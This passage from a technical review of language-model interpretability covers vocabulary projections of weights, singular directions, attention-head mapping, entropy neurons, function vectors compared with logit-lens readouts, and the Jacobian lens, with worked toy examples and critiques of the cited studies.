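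They also fine-tuned the last three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the resulting changes in weights. The changes to key vectors and to the query, key and value matrices often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The changes to value vectors and output matrices did not, which is odd because these weights write to the residual stream and should be the easiest to read. One possible reason is that the fine-tuned model ended in a new classifier instead of W_U, so training no longer pushed these weights to write in the directions of words.

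### Matching separately trained models

Two models that start from different random weights end up with unrelated coordinates, so comparing their neurons number by number is pointless. But we can compare the neurons' projections onto the vocabulary, because rotating a vector and W_U together doesn't change the scores, and both models' scores refer to the same tokens.

Dar and colleagues tested this on copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They projected the weights of two copies, correlated every vector in one with every vector in the other, and averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers. An assignment algorithm then paired each layer of the first model with one layer of the second to maximize the total of these averages. It tended to pair layers that had the same number. Without the projection, the pairing looked random.

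This test did find stability, but it differs from Tuomi's, in which the top-ten lists from five versions of Pythia shared only a token or two. Dar and colleagues compared scores over the whole vocabulary, which can show a weak similarity across thousands of tokens even if the top tokens differ. Part of that similarity could also arise without matching neurons. For example, if neurons at a certain depth tend to favour frequent words in both models, the layers will match even if no neuron in one model has a counterpart in the other.

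A more demanding test passed hidden states from GPT-2 Medium, translated through the two models' vocabularies, into the smaller GPT-2 trained to classify reviews. The combined model reached about 70% accuracy with 3 of 11 random seeds, but did no better than chance (50%) with the other eight.

### Singular directions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its list hard to interpret. Beren Millidge and Sid Black proposed in 2022 to read a matrix's singular directions instead. Singular value decomposition, used earlier on W_U, splits any weight matrix into a sum of simple steps:

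W = s₁ u₁r₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂r₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into separate steps. Each step measures how much of a direction r is in the input, multiplies that amount by a singular value s, and writes the result along a direction u. Millidge and Black projected these directions onto the vocabulary for the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2. In one late head of GPT-2 Medium, separate directions gave words for fire, rain and dogs. The direction with the largest singular value usually gave only very common words. Random matrices produced no meaningful word lists.

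They labelled 960 directions by hand and then had GPT-3 label the first 30 in each feed-forward matrix of three GPT-2 models. GPT-3 found a common theme in roughly 70% to 80% of them, with the lowest rates in early layers. It tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this. Directions with smaller singular values were harder to interpret by hand, but GPT-3 found little difference.

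Singular directions aren't always well defined, either. If two singular values are equal, rotating their two directions within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition. The toy head that swaps coordinates has two equal singular values. It writes along (1, 0) and (0, 1), which read as "Paris" and "Rome", but it is equally correct to say that it writes along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). In the second pair, the first direction gives all three tokens the same score, and the other has Paris at one end and Rome at the other. In a real matrix, if two singular values are close but not equal, the token lists are sensitive to small changes in the weights.

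When Millidge and Black removed the fire direction from its head, the probability of "fire" after a suitable prompt fell more than when they removed other directions. But such edits rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many other components do similar work. *Beyond Components* (2025) tests the approach on better-understood behaviour by splitting heads and feed-forward layers into singular directions on standard tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes the decomposition as a training-free replacement for sparse autoencoders.

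### Mapping every head in a model

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, criticize the singular-vector approach for listing what a head writes without showing which input leads to which output. They use the full table M instead. They collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital or adjective to comparative. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the top-ranked tokens in the first word's row (usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama's larger vocabulary). They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, 250 of 1,200 heads passed for at least one relation, while 5 random matrices did. In the other five models, no random matrix passed.

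These scores come from weights alone. To compare them with what the heads do in practice, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's output, and calculated the same score from the projection. The table shows how well the two scores correlated across heads. In each cell, the first number is for heads restricted to attending to the final word, and the second is for normal attention.

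| Model | Country to capital | Word to antonym | Copying names | Word to last letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.20 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.43 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.57 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.39 |

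The weights predict a head's output well for capitals and antonyms in every model family. Copying names depends more on context in GPT-2 and Pythia than in Llama. The figures for last letters are low partly because hardly any heads perform this task. The predictions also remained accurate for words that the model splits into several tokens, even though the table M has rows only for single tokens.

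However, both scores use W_U, so the correlation can't show whether W_U is the right way to read a head. It shows that heads' behavior in context matches their weights when both are read through W_U. As a more independent check, Elhelo and Geva used ablation. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of the prompt and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads.

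| Model | Capitals: intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Pronouns: intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 88% | 0% | 86% | 71% | 53% | 69% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 97% | 0% | 96% | 68% | 37% | 77% |
| Pythia 12B | 97% | 0% | 95% | 88% | 46% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 22% | 91% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 29% | 85% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

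The heads for capitals matter in all five models, and removing them from Pythia 12B left accuracy on other relations almost unchanged. The pronoun task asks for "she" after "mother" or "it" after "apartment". In Llama 3.1 8B, the weights predicted which heads would promote pronouns (the correlations were 0.89 and 0.79), but the model did just as well without 35 of those heads, presumably because it has other ways to find the pronoun. Weights can therefore correctly show what a component writes even when the model doesn't need that component.

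Weight readings can also reveal heads that a narrower study misses. Wang and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that mention two people, and found three heads that copy names and two that suppress them. Reading the weights identified all five, along with 21 other name-copying heads. Wang and colleagues had classed six of the 21 as backups, which take over if the main heads fail. The other 15 may play no part in that kind of sentence.

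### Labelling heads automatically

A list of 20 relations can't cover everything that heads do, so Elhelo and Geva also used GPT-4o to look for patterns. For each head, they chose the 30 tokens whose vectors the head amplifies most relative to their length, and took the five highest-scoring outputs for each token. They then asked GPT-4o to describe a pattern or say that there was none.

Two people who choose tokens differently can end up reading the same head from almost entirely different evidence. In GPT-2 XL, pairs chosen this way overlapped by an average of only 1% with the pairs that score highest in M, which favour tokens with long vectors.

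GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The rate per layer was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers but 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. Of 107 labelled heads, 38% had semantic patterns, such as going from a day to a month or from a month to a year, 36% had mechanical ones, such as capitalising a word, and 26% had linguistic ones, such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition". In 80% of the cases that humans checked, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern.

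### Direct and indirect effects

A projection covers only a component's direct effect, the part of its output that stays in the residual stream until W_U reads it. Later layers also react to what the component has written. If G(h) is the sum of all later updates to a state h, adding v changes the logits by

W_U v + W_U (G(h + v) − G(h))

as long as the normalisation's scale stays fixed. The first term is the projection, and the second is the indirect effect. Suppose a toy neuron adds (0.6, −0.2), which directly raises Paris by 1.2 and lowers Rome by 0.4. If a later layer responds by adding a further (−0.8, 0.8), the total effect is −0.4 for Paris and 1.2 for Rome. The projection names Paris, but the neuron makes the model more likely to write Rome.

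Indirect effects can be larger for early components, since more layers follow. Later layers may also remove what an early component writes. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added new associations to a GPT-2-sized model at various depths and measured how much of the written direction remained at the end. A write before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, and one in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. Drift is another problem for early layers, which may write in coordinates that W_U doesn't share.

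Elhelo and Geva partly correct for this on the input side. For all models except Llama 3.1 70B, they pass the token vectors through the first feed-forward layer before building M, because later heads never receive the raw vectors. This does not correct the output side. They also suspect that early heads compute general features that no list of tokens can express.

Geva and colleagues found patterns in value vectors at every depth of GPT-2. But GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so a readable list in an early layer could reflect the words the model has just processed rather than those it is about to produce.

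### Neurons that work through normalisation

A neuron in the last layer can have an effect that its projection doesn't show, even though no later layers can react to it. Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons, named after the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. These neurons have unusually long value vectors, but their projections are nearly flat, so they change all logits by about the same small amount. Weight decay would have shrunk such long vectors if they had no use.

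They work by making the hidden state longer. Give the toy model a third coordinate that W_U ignores, and let a neuron write 2.19 there. The state changes from (1.2, 0.4, 0) to (1.2, 0.4, 2.19), which is twice as long. Normalisation shrinks it back to its original length and so halves the first two coordinates:

| | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of the neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability without the neuron | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
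| Probability with the neuron | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less certain.

Real output matrices do map some directions to nearly zero. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found that the last dozen or so of W_U's 768 singular values are close to zero, and that entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. To confirm the mechanism, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, first normally and then with the normalisation's scale held fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They may help explain the earlier finding that predictions depend disproportionately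 on the directions W_U amplifies least.

In GPT-2, these neurons, among other things, lower the model's confidence when it is continuing a passage that repeats earlier text, which makes its error smaller if the repetition stops. No list of tokens could express this function, but a long value vector with a flat projection is a useful warning sign that one can check for without running the model.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Common words at the top of such a neuron's token list correctly reflect what it does, though in other lists they are usually a reason for suspicion.

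### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders provide another set of vectors to project. They approximate a hidden state as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

The strengths a_j depend on the input, but each direction f_j, usually called a feature, is fixed. A feature can therefore take the place of a value vector, and W_U f_j ranks the tokens it directly promotes. One can multiply f_j by W_U directly only if the autoencoder was trained on the residual stream or on vectors that a block adds to it. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers also train autoencoders on neuron activations. Each feature is then a combination of neurons, and one has to add up those neurons' value vectors before applying W_U.

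People more often describe a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most. These passages describe the feature's input, while the projection describes its output, so the two descriptions can differ and both be correct. For example, a feature that is active on the names of countries might promote the names of capitals. The passages are better for predicting where the feature will be active, and the projection is better for predicting what happens if someone amplifies it. To include indirect effects, one can add the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs and record which tokens become more likely. This also describes the feature's output, but it no longer relies on the weights alone.

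### Token tables for each layer

Oskin objects that an autoencoder is a second model, which someone has to understand before it can explain the first. *Through the Looking Glass* instead uses only the model's own weights and activations. To find which tokens drive a neuron, it replaces the vocabulary's usual vectors with a separate table for each layer. Oskin puts a token at the same position in many texts, records what the layer's feed-forward block receives there, and averages the results to get the token's entry in that layer's table. Comparing a neuron's key vector with these entries shows which tokens should make it fire.

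The change of coordinates can determine whether a connection between two components is visible. Oskin tested whether the table could predict how strongly an earlier component drives a later one. Reading the earlier component through W_U and the later one through its layer's table gave a correlation of −0.02, which would suggest that the components weren't linked. Reading both in the later layer's coordinates gave a modest correlation of 0.28, and the connections beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases.

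The weights can be used to predict the few tokens that most strongly activate a neuron. Predictions from the weights included 58.9% of a neuron's eight strongest drivers, 37 times the rate expected by chance, but accuracy fell below chance further down the list. About three quarters of what drives a neuron comes from concepts that the model has built in earlier layers, which don't correspond to any group of tokens.

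Activations are a better guide than weights alone to what a neuron contributes. Oskin found that the contribution depends about equally on the value vector and on when the neuron fires, and that the value vector alone narrows it down only to about a seventh of the vocabulary. Naming neurons by the predictions they actually push the model towards worked for nearly half of them, and those names also predicted how much damage deleting a neuron would do. Weights alone are a worse guide partly because, in models with gated feed-forward layers, which many recent models use, almost half the components behind a prediction fire with a negative strength, so their top tokens suggest the opposite of their actual effect.

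Combining the two kinds of evidence gives each component's direct contribution to the logit of a token t:

contribution = a · v · (g ⊙ (w_t − w̄)) / s

Here a is the component's activation, v is its value vector, and s is the normalisation's scale for this prompt. The gains g multiply the token's row w_t coordinate by coordinate, after the average row w̄ is subtracted from it. In Oskin's main model, which has GPT-2 Small's architecture, 53 components were enough to account for 90% of the net contribution to a typical prediction. Similar counts usually run to thousands. This one is lower largely because of how the contributions are counted. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so a few large positive ones can add up to 90% of the small remainder.

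Ablation shows that the small set of components affects the model's prediction. On average, Oskin could keep just eight components at a position, set all the others there to zero, and still get the same next token. Keeping eight random components instead never gave the same token in 115 predictions. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, between 2 and 16 components were enough.

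Worse models can have more readable weights. Oskin trained eight copies of the main model, and three did badly, with perplexities of 21.6 to 39.5 instead of about 19. On a measure of how well a neuron's weights identify the tokens that drive it, these three scored higher (41 to 49) than the five good copies (34 to 38). The bad copies' early layers also represented much less variety, which may be why their neurons were easier to read.

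## Function vectors that work but project to no readable answer

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when the prompt contains no examples of the task. Function vectors seem to work mostly by changing the model's answer through later layers, without promoting any particular word themselves. Projecting a component that works this way onto the vocabulary reveals little.

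Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced this ability to a small set of attention heads, ten in GPT-J, and used them to build a vector for each task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) built similar vectors in Pythia 12B. When asked for the last item of a list, Pythia was right 9% of the time without examples, 98% with the vector and 100% with ordinary examples. But when Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested both kinds of vector, along with the decoding method DoLa, on up to 36 models, many of the models showed no improvement.

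Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a simpler recipe that needs no search for heads:

v = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

The first average comes from 15 prompts that each contain five worked examples followed by a question, and the second comes from the same 15 questions without the examples. Nadaf then added αv to the hidden states of new prompts without examples and checked whether the model performed the task.

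The toy model shows why such a vector might not be readable. Suppose it has a third coordinate that W_U ignores, which is 1 after worked examples and 0 otherwise. France is (0, 1, 0) without examples and (0, 1, 1) with them, and Italy is (1, 0, 0) without them and (1, 0, 1) with them. The mean difference between activations with and without examples is (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that when the third coordinate is 1, a later layer looks up the capital, adding (2, 0, 0) for France and (0, 2, 0) for Italy.

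| Country | State without the vector | Top token | Final state with the vector | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 1, 0) | Rome | (2, 1, 1) | Paris |
| Italy | (1, 0, 0) | Paris | (1, 2, 1) | Rome |

The vector corrects both answers, but its projection gives every token a score of zero. A vector that directly promoted "Paris" would help with France but hurt with Italy, so a vector that works for every country has to act more like an instruction than an answer.

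### Steering success and lens success

Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, which makes 72 combinations of task and model. The tasks included antonyms, plurals, English-to-Spanish translation, the colour of an object and the first letter of a word. Each task had eight templates, or ways of wording the question. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

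Steering counted as successful if the model answered at least 10% of prompts correctly with the vector. The logit lens counted as successful if, at some layer, it ranked the first token of the correct answer in its top ten for at least 10% of prompts. Reversing the sentiment of a sentence has no single correct first token, so that task had its own measure. Nadaf had expected to find cases where the logit lens succeeded but steering failed, but there were very few.

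| | Lens succeeds | Lens fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steering succeeds | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

All three cases in the lower left come from Mistral, and they involve reversing a word's letters or a sentence's sentiment. The ten in the upper right come from all three model families.

The vectors carried over well from one wording to another. Nadaf took the vector from each template and applied it to the other seven, for a total of 4,032 directed pairs across all tasks and models. On the Llama base model, antonym vectors produced the right answer 74% of the time both on their own template and on the others, while Spanish vectors dropped from 83% to 66%. Vectors did not transfer measurably better between templates with similar styles of wording. This suggests that the vectors represent the task rather than the phrasing of the question.

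When Nadaf projected the vectors themselves, the top tokens were mostly unrelated to the task. Vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish steered with over 90% accuracy, but their top tokens included "deo", "aber", "aday" and "oman". Correct answers made up on average only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model. Chance matches produce lists like these when a vector favours no particular token. The first-letter task was a partial exception, because about 82% of its top tokens on the Llama base model were single characters, though not the right letters for particular words. A function vector's top tokens can therefore suggest the type of answer when all the answers look alike.

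### A simplified tuned lens and a nonlinear probe

The logit lens may have failed in the ten cases because the hidden states held the answers in different coordinates. To check this, Nadaf trained a simplified tuned lens for each layer. This test started from 14 failures instead of ten, apparently because it scored the sentiment task more strictly. The tuned lens eliminated only one of them, the first-letter task on Llama Instruct, where the top-ten rate rose from 4.7% to 12.8%.

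For a more flexible test, Nadaf trained a probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, on hidden states and correct answers, then tested it on words it had never seen. Nadaf also trained an identical control probe on the same states with the answers shuffled, so it could learn which answers were common but not which word each belonged to. A case counted as readable if the probe had the correct answer in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. Five of the ten cases met both criteria.

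The table lists all ten. The first two numeric columns give the share of correct answers with and without the function vector. The other columns give the share of prompts for which the correct token is in the top ten.

| Model and task | With vector | Without vector | Logit lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Llama base, category | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
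| Llama base, first letter | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama base, colour | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, first letter | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Gemma Instruct, first letter | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Gemma Instruct, colour | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Instruct, capital | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Mistral Instruct, colour | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
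| Mistral Instruct, synonym | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Nadaf overrates the five cases that the probe didn't resolve by treating them as the strongest evidence that steering can work where no decoder finds the answer. Three of them involve colours, and the task has only about eight colours. A probe that lists them all will score nearly 0.9 without any information about the object, as the control did. With the control so close to the maximum, the real probe could hardly have beaten it even if the state identified the colour perfectly. Counting only the probe's top-ranked answer would have been a better test.

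The synonym probe was limited in a different way, because it can learn to name only answers that appear in its training data, and different words usually have different synonyms. For the same reason, the probe scored zero on past tenses and plurals in the Gemma base model, where the plain logit lens scored 0.67 and 0.80. The remaining case is the first-letter task on the Llama base model, where the probe and its control were nearly tied.

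### What the gap is made of

The comparison also has a more basic problem. The steering scores come from prompts with the function vector, and the lens scores come from prompts without it. On the Llama base model, the vector raised accuracy on capitals from 8% to 88%, while the lens found the capital for 5.6% of unsteered prompts. Nadaf presents this as a gap of 82 points between steering and decoding. But about 80 of those points are simply the improvement from steering. The lens could have shown the missing capitals only if the unsteered model had worked them out and then failed to say them. (The split is approximate, because the 88% is for the best template and the 8% apparently isn't.)

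This also makes the tuned lens result unsurprising. Even a perfect forecast of the unsteered output would rarely contain the capital, because the unsteered model rarely gives it. Nadaf's version of the lens had two limitations, but removing them might not have changed much. It could only stretch and shift each coordinate separately, so unlike a full tuned lens it couldn't undo a rotation such as the toy model's quarter turn. Nadaf also trained it to minimise squared error against the last hidden state instead of to match the final predictions, and squared error gives most weight to the coordinates that vary most.

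Changing the 0.10 threshold affects the number of cases of steering without decoding more than it affects the argument. Nadaf's figures give four such cases with a threshold of 0.05 for both steering and the lens, and twenty with a threshold of 0.20.

Nadaf also applied the lens to steered states. On the Llama base model, the correct capital was in the top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts, whatever the template or layer. Nadaf takes this to mean that the vector changes the output without leaving a trace that the lens can read. That can't be true at the last layer, where the logit lens is the same calculation as the model's output step. If the steered model is about to write "Paris", "Paris" must rank first in the lens. Accuracy of 88% is therefore compatible with 7.8% only if the lens calculation left out the last layer or contained an error, if most correct answers come after the next token,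 or if Nadaf checked the lens for a different token from the one the model writes.

The lens may miss an answer that steering produces because the two were scored on different tokens. Nadaf scored steering on generated text of up to five tokens for most tasks, but scored the lens only on the first token. In a separate experiment, Billa steered Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris, and the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A search of that text finds "Paris", but a lens at the end of the prompt should find "the", because that is the next word.

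Spaces can cause the same problem, because "A" and "A" with a space before it are different tokens. For the first-letter task, Nadaf checked the lens output for the bare letter, although after "The first letter of apple is" a model would normally write the version with the space. Gemma Instruct got 41% of these questions right without steering, yet the letter was in the lens's top ten at most 8% of the time, even at the last layer. Since no function vector was involved, this 33-point gap must come from the scoring or the lens calculation. The difference between tokens may also explain part of the probe's success on this task, because a probe trained on bare letters learns to predict them whichever form the model would write.

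The same doubt applies to the differences Nadaf found between model families. In Mistral Instruct, steering raised the lens's score for colours from 0.01 to 0.92, while in several Llama and Gemma cases the score hardly changed. Nadaf concludes that Mistral's vectors write the answer into the residual stream and that the others work indirectly, perhaps by redirecting attention. But every steered model that answers correctly has to put the answer into its last hidden state at some point. The families also have different tokenizers and may phrase their answers differently. One could separate these explanations by using only prompts where the steered model's next token is the answer, looking for exactly that token, and leaving out the last layer.

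Comparing the last-layer lens with the model's output is an easy check for any experiment of this kind. Billa's results also fail it. Gemma-2-2B answered 60% of Billa's geography questions correctly, but the lens never exceeded 28%, even at the last layer. The software may have returned the last hidden state already normalised, in which case the lens would normalise it again and apply the learned gains twice. This would not affect results from the middle layers.

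Nadaf's simplest and most solid result is that a vector can steer a model to do a task very well without projecting to the task's answers. The projections don't depend on how anyone scored the generated text.

### Vectors that point to an answer

When a steering vector aims at one particular answer, the logit lens does predict whether it will work. Billa built 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, and compared the lens's best accuracy on each set with the largest effect that steering achieved. Across five models, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91. Some of this correlation comes from sets on which the lens scores zero, because steering tends to have no effect on them either. Without those sets, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or above on the larger ones.

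Billa and Nadaf reached opposite conclusions largely because they built their vectors from different comparisons. Billa compared prompts that have one answer with prompts that have another, so the difference contains the answer. Nadaf compared prompts with and without worked examples and averaged over many answers, which leaves mostly the task. The two kinds of vector also work best at different depths. Billa's steering towards Paris worked at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and had no effect at layer 13. Nadaf's vector for capitals worked best at around layer 5 of 32 in Llama Instruct, though capitals first became readable through the lens at layer 30. A task vector has to be added early enough for later layers to carry out the task.

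Even in Billa's data, a low lens score didn't mean that the information was missing. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, Billa's nonlinear network answered 88% of arithmetic problems correctly, while the lens got none right. At layer 23, the network got 89% right and the lens 69%. But Billa didn't train a control on shuffled answers, so the network may still have worked out some answers itself.

### A missing part in a photograph

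An independent case comes from a model that reads images. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, and asked models whether the part was visible. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly for only 29% of the edited photographs.

The researchers then tested how well different readouts of this model could tell edited photographs from originals. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edited photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is chance. A linear probe reached 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer onwards. For the logit lens, they scored each photograph by the probability of the digit that stood for "not visible", compared with the digits for the other two answers. The logit lens had an AUROC between 0.29 and 0.64 up to layer 32 of 36 and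 reached 0.75 at the output.

The hidden states clearly contained information that the lens did not turn into the right digit, but that information may not have been about the missing part. Luo and colleagues point out that editing an image leaves traces. When they trained probes on small regions of the image, a region far from the missing part worked as well as the region that had contained it (0.734 and 0.727). The probe may have learned to detect retouching, which was irrelevant to the question, so there was no reason to expect the answer digits to reflect it.

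### What an absent token can show

A word's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. An instruction to name capitals need not resemble the name of any capital, and a trace of retouching need not resemble the words "not visible". Absence is stronger evidence when there is good reason to expect the word at that layer, for instance because the same lens reliably shows it on similar prompts where the model is known to use it.

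Checking a readout with a second lens adds little reassurance if both lenses miss the same information. *LatentLens* (2026) compared readouts of the hidden states at image positions in four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens did better than the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and worse in the other three. The paper's own readout method beat both by a wide margin on every model.

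The projection can also preserve information that doesn't appear as a word. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models scenes of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes on the hidden states could recover nearly everything about the scene. Probes given only the final logits for "yes" and "no" recovered mainly whether the image had been degraded, for example by blurring. Probes given a longer list of logits could also recover the sphere's size and whether it was metal or rubber, although the question mentioned neither and the top of the list showed only a yes or a no.

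## The Jacobian lens on Claude, Qwen and GPT-2

A direct projection ignores what later layers do with a vector, which is why function vectors look like nonsense when projected this way. The Jacobian lens approximates the effect of those layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the lens to find the words that a hidden state disposes a model to say, immediately or later in the text.

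### The effect of a small change

If we change one coordinate of a hidden state slightly and let the model run on, the final hidden states change too, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to its size, so a matrix can describe it. The entry in row i and column j says how fast coordinate i of the final state changes when coordinate j of the earlier state does. This matrix is the Jacobian. For a hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and a final state at position t′, it is

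∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

Every prompt and every pair of positions has its own Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues take the average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

They then multiply a hidden state by this matrix and apply the model's own final step:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

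If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no offset and needs no training. Computing the matrices takes one backward pass for each coordinate of the residual stream, on each passage. For Sonnet 4.5, the calculation stops one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

Suppose that later layers in the toy model with the quarter turn rotate every state back. Raising the second coordinate of the turned state by 0.1 then raises the first coordinate of the final state by 0.1, and raising the first coordinate of the turned state by 0.1 lowers the second coordinate of the final state by 0.1. The Jacobian is therefore [0 1; −1 0], the same matrix that the tuned lens learned. It maps (−0.4, 1.2) to (1.2, 0.4), which the lens decodes as "Paris".

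On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a concept's general effect with its use in that prompt. For example, in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the representation of a spider should make "8" more likely, but it wouldn't in most other texts. The effect shared across uses of the concept is to make the word "spider" more likely at some point.

Averaging across prompts keeps the effects they share. Suppose that raising the second toy coordinate changes the final state in the direction (1, 1) on one prompt and (−1, 1) on another. The opposite effects on Paris cancel and the effect on Rome remains, so the average is (0, 1). For this reason, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

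### What survives the averaging

Averages of matrices can behave oddly, though. A quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve a vector's length, but their average turns every vector into zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared average and individual Jacobians in four open models and found that their singular values differed clearly. They therefore asked which directions an average Jacobian favours. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of its effect into three factors:

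‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

- a(v) is the average size of the change that v causes in the final states.
- ρ_τ(v), the lag coherence, is the share of that effect that survives averaging over later positions.
- ρ_c(v), the context coherence, is the share that then survives averaging over prompts.

In the example above, each prompt's response has a length of 1.41 and the average of the responses has a length of 1, so the context coherence is 0.71.

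The lens thus favours directions whose effects are large and stay much the same from token to token and from text to text. A document's topic is likely to have such a direction, but the next word's part of speech is unlikely to, because it keeps changing. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where they could control how long each hidden variable persisted and how fast it changed. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run.

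They also found that the lens's strongest directions scored higher than random ones on all three factors in the four open models, but they tested only one layer and one dataset. They analyzed the strongest directions of J as a whole. The direction for a particular word is a mixture of these, weighted by how well each one's effect matches the word's row in W_U.

None of the three factors depends on how much of a state's variance a direction explains. This fits a finding on Claude that small sets of the lens's word directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states at any layer. A direction can also be coherent without the model using it to reason, so interventions are still needed to test whether the model uses it.

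### A derivative and a regression

The tuned lens's matrix works like a regression, so it can include things that later layers have yet to compute. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains that a derivative is less prone to this because it measures the effect of slightly increasing a concept, and such a small change is unlikely to trigger new processing.

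The toy model can show this if a later layer adds (2, −1) whenever the second coordinate is above 0.5, which replaces Rome with Paris. Suppose the hidden states in ordinary text are all either (0, 0) or (0, 1). The final states are then (0, 0) and (2, 0). A regression learns to turn (0, 1) into (2, 0), which is read as "Paris".

To find the derivative, we raise the second coordinate from 1 to 1.01. The switch is already on, so the layer still adds (2, −1), and the output changes only by 0.01 in the second coordinate. The Jacobian is the identity, and the lens gives "Rome", which is what the layer contains.

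This advantage disappears if the later layers respond in proportion to their input. In the two models that the tuned lens couldn't tell apart, the later layers turned every state in the same way. The two models also have identical Jacobians, so the Jacobian lens would read "Paris" in both.

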